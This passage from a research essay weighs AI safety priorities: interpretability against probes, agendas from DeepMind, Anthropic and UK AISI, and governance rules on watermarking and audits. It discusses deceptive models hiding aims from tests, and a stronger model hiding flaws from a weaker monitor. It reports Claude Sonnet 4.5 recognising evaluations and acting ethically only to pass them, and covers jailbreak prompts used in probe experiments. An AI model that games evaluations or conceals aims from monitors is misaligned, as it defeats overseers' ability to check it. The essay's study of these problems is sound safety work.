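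| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |

Testing and monitoring ranked highest, a favorable result for the part of technical governance that evaluates models. Security areas scored well on importance, but most scored lower on tractability. Verification ranked lower, if hardware monitoring, in 49th place, is representative of it.

The survey has no score for outsiders' access. "Access control" in the table means keeping people away from the weights. Secure access for auditors was part of an area called auditing mechanisms, which too few people rated. The other three areas in the accountability category, which include watermarking and automated compliance checks, also got too few ratings. The IAPS researchers had also deliberately left out policy work to focus on technical measures in or around the model. The survey therefore can't show that experts consider access or auditing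 unimportant.

Interpretability areas are scattered across the ranking. Seven or eight people, presumably mostly the same ones, rated each area, so these areas are easier to compare with one another than with areas that different specialists rated. The respondents clearly rated validating and applying interpretability methods above studying superposition and searching for features and circuits, the two areas closest to what Sharkey and colleagues call decomposition. Sparse autoencoders performed poorly in *AuditBench* a year later, which fits this preference, although one experiment with one set of tools can't confirm it.

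Respondents were sharply split on the importance of feature and circuit analysis. Only two sets of seven ratings match the published average and variance: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. In both, most respondents thought the work important, at least two disagreed, and nobody gave it a 3, the rating closest to the average. Respondents agreed much more closely about validating and applying interpretability methods.

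The exact rankings are unreliable because there were so few ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have come third if one of them had answered 4 instead of 5. The survey was also anonymous, so the IAPS researchers couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own work.

### What a combined score can hide

Multiplying the averages penalises areas that do well on one statement and badly on the other. Access control has an importance of 4.75 and a tractability of 2.75, while finding better ways to learn people's preferences has 3.60 and 3.67. The second area scores slightly higher when the ratings are multiplied (13.20 to 13.06) and slightly lower when they are averaged (3.63 to 3.75). Neither calculation is obviously right, because the ratings measure agreement with a statement rather than a quantity such as lives saved per dollar.

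Neither calculation shows prerequisites, either. Suppose a funder can pay for two of three projects, which experts have rated as follows:

| Project | Importance | Tractability | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor for lying | 5 | 4 | 20 | 4.5 |
| A better test of hacking ability | 3 | 4 | 12 | 3.5 |
| A set of confirmed lies | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3.0 |

The monitor and the hacking test score highest in both columns, and their products add up to 32. But the experts rated the monitor's tractability at 4 because they assumed that somebody would collect confirmed lies to test it on. If nobody does, its tractability falls to 1 and its product to 5, so the two projects are worth only 17 together. Funding the monitor and the collection of confirmed lies would be worth at least 20, even if the lies had no other use. Adding up such scores is crude, but rating each project as if the others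 didn't affect it would be a mistake whatever the exact numbers.

The wording of the importance statement makes this harder to correct, because it covers both solving an area's problems "and implementing the resulting solutions". One respondent might credit feature analysis with every monitor that people could eventually build from it, while another might count only the features. The first could then rate it 5 and the second 1, even if they agree about which work depends on which. This may explain some of the split over feature and circuit analysis.

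The tractability statement has a different bias. It fixes the budget at $10 million and the period at two years, so long projects score badly even if they are worth doing. The IAPS researchers recognised this and separately listed important but less tractable areas, including confidential computing, access control and the mechanisms of models' reasoning. They suggest that such work needs larger programmes lasting several years. They also recommend subsidising researchers' access to frontier models, but they list this among the "enablers" of other research and do not rank it.

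### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Research agendas sometimes make dependencies clearer because they have to explain how different areas of research fit together. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two lines of defence against misalignment, which it defines as an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. The first is to train the model not to pursue harmful goals. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access so that it can't do severe harm if the training fails.

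DeepMind's researchers call interpretability an enabler that can strengthen other measures, rather than one of these two lines of defence. They also count better estimates of a model's uncertainty and safer system designs as enablers. This is close to the meaning of "enabler" in Section 1, since developers could still train, monitor and restrict their models without interpretability, but probably less well.

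Partly because they find it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030, they favour measures that developers can quickly add to their existing training methods. Some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether they would be ready in time. This is a reason not to wait for complete reverse engineering, but it doesn't count against probes. The agenda includes using a model's internal activations to detect people trying to misuse it.

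Interpretability can be an "enabler" and still be important. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the interpretability paper, is a core contributor to DeepMind's agenda, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists interpretability among the company's safety teams.

DeepMind's researchers say that technical solutions are "only half of the picture" and that effective governance should complement them. They especially want agreed standards, so that competition doesn't push companies to neglect safety. Their agenda excludes governance and harms that no single developer could prevent. However, some of their work against misuse, such as evaluating dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights, would fit into Reuel and colleagues' grid.

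They also describe one way alignment research could help governance. If developers learn to train models towards any chosen target, regulators could require behaviour that is hard to define exactly, such as dealing fairly with customers. Regulators could still write more exact rules without this advance in alignment.

### Anthropic's list of open problems

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* groups problems that individual members of the company's Alignment Science team thought important. The team calls it a "tasting menu" and says that it is neither complete nor a list of what they are working on.

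They discuss interpretability as part of evaluating alignment. A model can give harmless answers for the wrong reasons, so they want to supplement tests of its behaviour with studies of how it reached its answers. Such studies might speed up audits, improve oversight during training, and help predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. As in DeepMind's agenda, interpretability would support other safety work.

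The team doesn't list open problems in mechanistic interpretability, but refers readers to Anthropic's separate interpretability team. The team gives more space to other ways of understanding a model, such as studying how its persona affects its behaviour or whether its written reasoning reflects the real reasons for its answers. The brief treatment of interpretability probably reflects how the company divides its work more than a low opinion of the field.

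Activation monitoring appears in a different group, on AI control. Control means surrounding a model with safeguards that would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. Anthropic's researchers call activation monitoring a less ambitious alternative to understanding a model's thinking. In their example, a weak model checks code from a stronger one. The weak model may miss a security flaw, or the stronger model may deliberately hide it. A probe that reads the stronger model's activations might avoid both problems, because it is hard for a model to control its activations.

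Researchers need to train the probe on examples of insecure code, though, and may have to make these up. The probe could then miss the flaws that the model actually writes. Anthropic's team considers this a substantial risk and wants more research before companies rely on such monitors in their products.

Technical governance is nearly absent. The item called "learned governance" concerns rules for groups of AI agents that work together, not the governance of AI companies. The closest match is capability evaluation, which the team hopes will help experts agree about AI's effects on society. The team adds that tests related to weapons of mass destruction belong in secure laboratories and should involve governments.

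### The UK institute's safety cases

As a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) might be expected to give technical governance more attention. It sets out its work in *Our Research Agenda*, dated 6 May 2025 according to a summary by the trade association techUK, *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). AISI chooses its topics partly by how severe a risk is and how much the most advanced AI adds to it. It also considers whether a government-backed organisation is the best one to work on a solution, so it may leave out a topic simply because another organisation is better suited to it.

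AISI's research agenda has no section on interpretability, but mentions it for particular tasks, such as catching a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. AISI considers it essential to compare probes with methods that only use a model's outputs for this task. AISI also wants to prepare for models whose written reasoning is missing or unreadable. Probes might matter more for those models, because some output-only methods depend on reading that reasoning.

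Much of AISI's alignment work starts from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, a post about the agenda, describes how researchers sketch the argument, look for gaps, and try to turn each gap into a problem specialists can work on.

One such gap concerns scalable oversight of tasks that people can't easily check. Even if this oversight makes a model honest in training, a situation it meets after release might make it behave maliciously. AISI would like researchers to find such situations in advance, perhaps by studying the model's internals, so that developers can include them in training. It calls this problem "eliciting bad contexts".

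Defining the problem separately helps two groups of researchers. Interpretability researchers get a useful target without having to reverse-engineer the whole network. Scalable oversight researchers can work on their own part, assuming that someone else will find the bad contexts. The safety case depends on a solution to this problem because it needs both groups to succeed, but they can work in parallel.

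AISI makes firmer claims elsewhere about which problems must be solved first. It considers honesty, at least on some subjects, probably necessary for systems far more capable than people to be safe. It also says that certain flaws in scalable oversight must be fixed before anyone uses these methods in practice. In one method, two AI systems debate and a person judges, but a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument whose error would take an honest one far too long to find. Neither claim is about interpretability, although interpretability could help with both honesty and oversight.

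AISI gave interpretability a page of its own in the Alignment Project, a programme that offered outside researchers up to £1 million. In AISI's *Interpretability*, the institute says that the field "may be crucial" for understanding models as they grow more sophisticated. Its questions include:

- Do all models that deceive people have to use some common internal mechanism?
- Are probes for lying really detecting an intention to deceive, or something else, such as the model's idea of what the user believes?
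- Can researchers get the benefits of sparse autoencoders at a fraction of the cost?
- Will today's methods work on models that reason in their activations rather than in words, or that use concepts people don't have?

AISI hasn't necessarily changed its view of the field's importance. It arranged its research agenda by risks and solutions, and the Alignment Project by academic discipline, so that people could find the questions closest to their expertise. *Our priority research areas* notes that a section's level of detail doesn't indicate its importance, and that the sections run roughly from theory to experiment.

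Technical governance is easier to find in AISI's research agenda than in the companies' agendas, but most of it is assessment. The institute tests models, works on the statistics of evaluation, reports to policymakers and helps develop international protocols. Its agenda has no section on checking where chips are or how much compute a developer used, but AISI doesn't publish all of its research objectives, so people there may still work on these problems.

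### Why the rankings differ

The rankings differ mostly because the organizations were answering different questions. IAPS asked what $10 million could achieve in two years. DeepMind's researchers looked for measures that a developer could adopt quickly, while AISI's agenda concentrates on work that suits a government body. Interpretability can be a modest use of $10 million and still be a useful addition to a developer's defences and a good subject for an academic grant.

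The choice of respondents also affected the results for access and auditing. Few of the survey's respondents came from policy or governance, and hardly any chose to rate accountability. Regulators and auditors might well rank access near the top, but they also have a professional interest in it, just as people who build evaluations do in evaluations.

The split over feature and circuit analysis is harder to explain away, since the respondents chose the same category and read the same statements. Some may have interpreted the importance statement differently, but respondents probably also disagree about whether this work will make AI safer. The same applies to hardware, where monitoring and verification built into chips had one of the ten widest splits in the survey, as did tamper-proofing, data centre security and chips that compute on encrypted data.

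A future survey could ask each respondent to name the one unsolved problem that most limits their own area, and to say how they would change their tractability rating if somebody solved it. This could separate disagreements about an area's value from disagreements about how much it depends on other areas, without the 10,920 questions needed to ask how each of 105 areas affects every other. If many people in different areas named access to frontier models, for example, funders would have a reason to pay for it that the current scores don't show.

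## Whether interpretability has to be solved first

Expert surveys and company research agendas mostly treat interpretability as something that makes other safety work easier. Some people think far more depends on it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic and first author of the 2016 list of concrete problems, made a well-known case for this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He believes nobody can stop AI progress, but people can change the order in which they build things. He wants interpretability to succeed before AI reaches "an overwhelming level of power".

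### The case for putting it first

Stated strictly, the argument has five premises:

- AI systems may soon be so capable and autonomous that one with harmful hidden aims could do enormous damage.
- Training can give a model such aims, and the ability to hide them, without its developers intending either.
- A model that hides its aims can behave well whenever people test it, so its behaviour is unreliable evidence.
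- The model's internal computations would give the aims away.
- Nothing else can reveal the aims or stop the model from acting on them.

If all five are true, developers need reliable interpretability before they deploy such systems, which makes it a prerequisite for safety.

Amodei argues for the first three. He writes that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, so they can't foresee what training will produce. He compares questioning a possibly deceptive model to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, since you may learn something from the answer but could hardly rely on it.

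Amodei supports the claim about internal computations with an ambition more than a result. He hopes for a "brain scan" with a high chance of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again. But training until the scan looks clean might only teach the model to pass the scan. Anthropic had also found only about 30 million features in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the company had found perhaps 3% of them.

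Amodei's essay doesn't include the last premise, that nothing else would work. He finds it "basically unacceptable" that people are totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work, but ending total ignorance would require much less than a reliable scan. He also calls the race between interpretability and AI's capabilities "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance makes problems somewhat easier to diagnose. In practice he treats interpretability as an enabler, though an unusually important one.

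Amodei's timetable supports the same conclusion. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On that schedule, the scan would arrive at least three years after the AI it was needed for. Amodei proposes that democracies restrict chip exports to China and use part of the resulting lead, perhaps one or two years, to work on interpretability. That would not close a three-year gap, although Anthropic had a more ambitious goal of detecting most model problems reliably by 2027. Anyone who holds the strict version of the argument would have to ask for a longer delay. The proposal also makes interpretability depend on a governance measure, since the lead lasts only if the export controls work.

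Amodei has other reasons for wanting interpretability, and none of them requires solving it first. Developers find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trial and error, and seeing the model's internals might let them block many at once. Lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain. And if researchers found deceptive reasoning inside a model, that might settle a dispute about risk that so far rests largely on theory.

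### Whether a look inside would be reliable

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He gave up that view in a personal post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He later added a correction acknowledging that Amodei had not explicitly claimed interpretability was the only such path.

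Nanda argues that people who distrust behavioural tests hold interpretability to a lower standard. They ask what happens if the model fakes its answers, but rarely ask as rigorously what happens if an interpretability tool misses something. He expects neither approach to be highly reliable for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without a breakthrough. By highly reliable he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

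Some of Nanda's reasons also appear in the open-problems paper. The tools make errors, and nobody has a correct description of a model's contents to check the results against. He adds that models seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside their cleaner structure. A tool may show that deception is present, but failing to find any is only weak evidence that there is none, because nobody knows how much of the model they would have to understand to rule it out. A clever model might also learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool can't read them. Nanda isn't very confident in this forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might one day find better methods.

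He would use interpretability as one layer among several. A probe takes little enough compute to run all the time, and an alarm from it can trigger a slower check, such as having a second language model read the first one's written reasoning. As with repeated audits, even a mediocre layer is useful if it catches problems the others miss.

If three safeguards each catch 90% of dangerous actions and their misses are unrelated, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three, which is Nanda's standard. But if 2% of dangerous actions are ones that none of the safeguards can detect, at least 20 in 1,000 get through, and improving each safeguard on the other 98% hardly helps.

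One reader who replied to Nanda made a better case for treating interpretability as a prerequisite than Amodei's essay does. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same results in every test, telling them apart requires some information from inside the model, however much work goes into those tests. Two models that behaved identically on every possible input would be equally safe, but no test covers every input. The reader concluded that laboratories can't just advance each line of research separately and use the results as they arrive, because some insights may have to come before others.

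But the reply, like the identical denials in Section 3, is a stronger argument for access to activations than for reverse engineering. It also leaves out AI control, which can work whatever the model's aims are. Another reader pointed out that control research usually assumes that questioning the model won't work. So for systems that people can still contain, interpretability is not the only thing that would stop the model from acting on its aims.

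For superintelligence, control might fail too. Interpretability could then be necessary, but even solving as much of it as possible might not make deployment safe. Nanda sees three options in that case: don't build superintelligence, rely on less powerful AI systems to find better methods, or take the risk of deploying it without fully reliable safeguards.

Nanda's own portfolio also has a weak point. He thinks reading a model's written reasoning is an easier way to make progress than interpreting its activations. Some readers doubted that the most dangerous models would reason in words that people can read. If those models don't, the portfolio loses one of its best methods, and interpreting activations becomes more important.

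One reader suggested a lower standard, that developers may only need to know whether each generation of models is more deceptive than the last, which doesn't require a complete list of features. Developers would still need a measure that means the same thing in both generations. Nanda wrote that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in a new generation of models.

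A search for deceit would also miss one kind of danger. As another reader pointed out, a model might harm people while sincerely believing that it was helping them, in which case its internal computations would contain no malicious plan to detect.

### Whether an explanation has to be mechanistic

Nanda still wants researchers to invest in interpretability, but Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott would cut the resources that go to its mechanistic branch. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that reverse engineering is the wrong way to study a system as complex as an advanced AI model, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following individual molecules. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, about a kilobyte. An explanation that short would be around a billion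 times smaller than the model, and it would probably leave out the unusual cases in which risks often arise.

They also think the field has a poor record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, but in 2020 researchers found that setting some of the classifier's layers to random values barely changed the maps. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, did one task. The components they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

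Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons and doesn't try to explain each part. Researchers find the pattern associated with honesty, for example, and then strengthen or suppress it. Hendrycks has worked on this method, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. He has also long been sceptical of interpretability. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) left interpretability out because of such doubts, as one of its authors wrote in a discussion of Nanda's later work. Readers can't tell from a list alone whether an omission like this was deliberate.

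Representation engineering also involves looking inside the model, so the critique is aimed at reverse engineering. Someone could accept all of Amodei's worries about deception and still fund representation engineering. The compression argument is also weaker against limited goals. A paragraph can't reproduce everything a model does, but a developer may want to know only one thing, such as whether the model's answer to a user matches what it internally represents as true.

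In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers the claim that neural networks are too complex to understand. He points out that they are closed, deterministic systems designed by people, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that the explanations will be short enough to use. One reader of Nanda's post, who had a background in neuroscience, thought that easy experiments would not remove the basic difficulties that hold neuroscience back.

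Potts also lists cases in which studying networks led to better ones. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image mattered to a classifier, and used it to find one that outperformed the best classifier of the time. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers improve a newer family of language models. These examples counter the claim that interpretability never has practical benefits, but the improvements were in performance rather than safety.

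Potts largely agrees with the sceptics about safety, even though interpretability is one of his favourite research areas. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's circuits or activations to find or fix the problem.

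If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. On this view, testing is the main method now and interpretability takes a larger role later, so the research has to start well before anyone depends on it.

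### Sparse dictionaries against simple probes

Sharkey and colleagues write that many open problems in interpretability must be solved before people can get many of the field's benefits. This is a narrower claim than one about safety as a whole. A Google DeepMind experiment from early 2025 is directly relevant because it compared the field's most elaborate popular tool with one of its simplest on a practical task.

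Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect users who ask a chatbot for something harmful. The probes used activations from the 20th layer of Gemma 2, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on 4,046 prompts and set aside 1,014 similar ones for testing. Another 3,850 prompts came from other collections and used tricks absent from the training prompts.

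Some prompts wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak, such as a role-play, while others made a harmful-looking request innocent, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. The researchers held back two of the jailbreaks for the unfamiliar prompts and switched to other innocent tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters.

Smith and colleagues expected an ordinary linear probe, which learns from labels, to do well on familiar prompts. They thought a probe limited to a few meaningful latents from the dictionary might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

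| What the probe could read | Result |
|---|---|
| All the activations | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts |
| One latent from the dictionary | Could not fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 latents | Good on familiar prompts, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Latents from a dictionary with further training on chats | Closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe |
| The dictionary's reconstruction of the activations | Significantly worse than the real activations on unfamiliar prompts |

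The last row suggests that the dictionary lost information the probe needed. Smith and colleagues could not explain why the latents did badly. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the ordinary probe was combining many concepts. Or the concept may exist, and the dictionary failed to learn it.

The dictionaries did help the researchers find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the final comparison. The ordinary probes might otherwise have learned to detect brackets, so the comparison slightly favored the probes.

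One experiment on one concept is weak evidence by itself, but Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested dictionary-based probes under harder conditions, including scarce data, wrong labels and very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, and found no consistent advantage over simple methods. Dictionaries at first seemed promising for finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, these results were "substantially more negative" than those the team had published a few months earlier. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that, given more time, they could probably have found the stray brackets without a dictionary.

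DeepMind's team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of this and similar work elsewhere. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had put too much effort into the method, though they did not call it useless.

These results count against the narrower claim when the task is to detect a concept that people can already name. The ordinary probe worked very well although nobody had settled what a feature is or how to divide a network correctly. But the failure of the dictionaries is roughly what Sharkey and colleagues would predict, since they had warned that the method lacked sound foundations. With better theory, DeepMind's researchers might at least have known which of their two explanations was right.

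### The pragmatic turn

Because of this, Nanda became "a big convert to probes", as he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. His team also changed its goal from complete reverse engineering to whatever seems most useful for preparing for AGI, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes.

The team now tries to tie each project to a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for a larger safety goal. Success on the test should convince the researchers that they have moved closer to the goal. In 2024 they judged dictionaries by their accuracy in reconstructing activations at a given level of sparsity. These scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what a better score would make possible. The team thinks it learned far more from practical tests such as the one on harmful prompts. It also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying simple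 methods like prompting, probing and steering first, and inventing something more complicated only if these fail.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, and misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher.

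This is better evidence for Amodei's distrust of behavioural tests than anything in his essay. The tests had failed on a leading model, and work on its activations partly repaired them. But the repair needed only one direction in activation space and didn't require an explanation of how the model recognises a test. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda noted that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods. Anthropic might also have made progress by writing more realistic tests, so even steering may not have been necessary.

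One reader objected to the pivot, arguing that major scientific advances often come from curiosity and that Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of a theory of mechanics before he had one. If researchers pursue only projects with a visible benefit within ten years, they may never find the theory the field lacks. Another reader answered that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that these can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

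*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, raises a more specific worry about comparisons with simple methods. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but interpretability projects are judged against methods that skip it. Projects then survive if they score well, whether or not anyone understands more as a result. The post mentions newer tools that describe a model's activations in words. People can't trace which part of an activation led to the description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had.

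Both criticisms seem fair as warnings against the whole field copying one laboratory. DeepMind's team allows some curiosity-driven research, as long as researchers limit their time on it and check the results against a proxy task. The team also says it is not asking others to stop ambitious reverse engineering. A practical test can show that a method failed, but researchers can't get a replacement theory from the test alone.

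### What decomposition has found

The best results for decomposition concern the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Amodei describes how Anthropic's researchers traced how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the idea of a capital activates Austin. The researchers also saw the model plan rhymes ahead when writing poetry and use the same concepts in different languages.

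A probe could have confirmed that the model was representing Texas, but only if somebody had thought to look for it. It would not have shown that this representation led to Austin. To show that, researchers have to divide the computation into parts and follow the connections between them, or at least intervene on parts they already suspect are involved.

These findings are a small sample, since Anthropic had traced only a few circuits by hand by April 2025 and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. An example with a known answer is also easier to check than a model's reasons for deceiving someone, because researchers would recognise "Texas" as a sensible step but might miss a step in an unfamiliar plan.

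There is less evidence that decomposition helps people find faults. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams in an auditing game at Anthropic made good use of interpretability tools, but sparse autoencoders helped little in *AuditBench*. Smith and colleagues still expect dictionaries to be useful when a model does something strange and nobody has a hypothesis. People can use a dictionary to form one and then check it by other means, so the dictionary doesn't have to be complete or even very accurate.

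### Uses that went ahead and uses that still wait

Researchers have put interpretability to several uses without first solving its foundational problems. They have used probes to monitor models for concepts that people can name, such as harmful requests and lying. They have also detected planted backdoors and steered a frontier model well enough to make a test of it more informative.

Better foundations might still reduce how much developers have to retest probes whenever a model changes, which would make these uses easier.

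Tracing an unfamiliar chain of reasoning probably needs more, since researchers must first divide the computation into meaningful parts. They can do this roughly in some cases with current methods. Nobody yet knows how often the result would be good enough to explain a dangerous decision.

Ruling out hidden aims is the use of interpretability that seems most likely to need better foundations first, because it requires some way to know what a search has missed. One of Nanda's readers suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Another replied that existing explanations cover more like 20% to 50% of the tiny parts they set out to explain. Nanda questioned what such percentages even mean, because a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour while including details that nobody has understood. Until researchers agree on what it means to understand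 a given share of a model, a developer can't tell a regulator how much of it a search for hidden aims has covered.

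## Whether AI governance has to wait for technical tools

Regulators may have to decide what to require of AI developers long before interpretability is reliable. Reuel and colleagues start from the premise that the barriers to governing AI are often "at least partly technical". Read strictly, this means that nobody can make a rule until the tools for it exist, but it could also mean that legislators can make the rule at any time and officials will enforce it badly without them.

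Reuel and colleagues seem to hold the looser view. They write that governments often lack the tools for "successfully implementing" their proposals, but acknowledge that many governance problems may depend mostly on non-technical solutions. Three problems from their grid can help test this view, because each has since been covered by a rule or a detailed proposal for one.

### Marking AI-generated content

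The European Union made its rule on AI-generated content before the technical tools were ready. Article 50 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to mark such content so that others can detect it. Reuel and colleagues called detection requirements of this kind "currently unrealizable".

Hidden watermarks in AI-generated content work better in images and sound than in text, where changes are harder to hide. Labels in a file's metadata are easy to remove. Programs that try to recognise AI content without any mark have sometimes proved unreliable in independent tests. Two similar models might also produce watermarks that nobody can tell apart, so a forger could make one company's model look responsible for another's output. It is unclear how a detector should treat a real photograph that someone has touched up with AI.

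A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text. In the design from Section 4, about 70% of a watermarked text's words come from the favoured halves of the vocabulary. A person writing 1,000 words would use about 500 favoured words by chance, give or take 16. If someone reworded half of a 1,000-word watermarked text, it would still have about 600 favoured words, a count that fewer than one in a billion human texts of that length would reach. If they reworded 90% of it, it would have about 520, which about one in nine human texts would reach. The watermark would therefore expose careless copying, but another language model can reword nearly all of an essay in seconds.

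The rule now applies, at least in part. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a law firm's summary, any system that reaches the market on or after 2 August 2026 must mark its audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format from the start, while providers of older systems have until 2 December. This grace period comes from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from another law firm, reports that the European Commission has published guidelines on these duties and that a voluntary code of practice covers marking.

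As adopted in 2024, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that is robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible. A provider can therefore comply by using a mark that a determined person, usually someone other than the provider, could remove. "Unrealizable" fairly describes the aim of recognising AI content wherever it appears, but providers can mark their own output today.

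The delay did little harm, since it lasted only four months for systems already on the market. The weakness of the tools does more harm, because a missing mark proves almost nothing. A newspaper that receives an unmarked video of a politician still has to find out where it came from. If readers learn to expect marks on AI content, they may trust an unmarked fake more than they would have before.

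The same amendments contain a clearer case of a rule that had to wait. The EU postponed its requirements for many high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay is meant to ensure that technical standards, guidelines and national authorities are in place before enforcement begins. Job applicants will go without the law's protection for 16 more months. But the EU mostly lacked agreed documents and working offices, neither of which requires a scientific discovery.

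### Auditing developers

Illinois also legislated before the tools were ready. On 6 July 2026 its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called SB 315. The act's main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles part of the counting question from Section 4, but the definition doesn't mention training text written by another model.

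California and New York have similar laws, but only Illinois requires an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor must determine whether the developer substantially complied with the law, above all with its duty to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, but the developer chooses its own thresholds. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer can forbid her to copy them or take notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, except that the developer can pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on what she finds.

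How much she can establish depends on how deep the audit goes. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and his co-authors, describes four levels of assurance. The last column gives their forecasts from January 2026, which for levels 3 and 4 assume that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Length | What an auditor can find | What she would still miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
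| 2. Moderate | Months | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; broken promises in the areas she examines | Hidden training runs; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3. High | Years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

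The Illinois General Assembly did not specify a level. The auditor probably needs at least level 2, because checking whether a developer followed its plan requires looking at what the developer did.

Suppose the developer has promised in the plan to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. At level 1, the auditor can read the test reports. At level 2, she can rerun some of the tests and interview the people who approved the release. She would probably not discover, at either level, a model that the developer trained secretly and used only internally. She would also find it hard to judge whether the promised tests were good enough, because she has no agreed standard to compare them with.

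An accurate audit can also mislead people who assume it covers more than it does. The auditor might examine a company's best-known product while the company uses a riskier version internally. The company might also give the product a new tool or relax a filter a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits, whereas Illinois requires only an annual audit.

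TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected mainly to the lack of standards. Its representative told legislators that without national standards or certifications, auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations." Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Both may be right, since a firm can have capable staff and still lack an agreed measure of good practice.

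*Frontier AI Auditing* supports part of TechNet's case, noting that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and generally require only that a company have some safety policy. But its authors favour audits, and several work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems. Both lead authors of the governance paper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two papers are not independent evidence that auditing is difficult.

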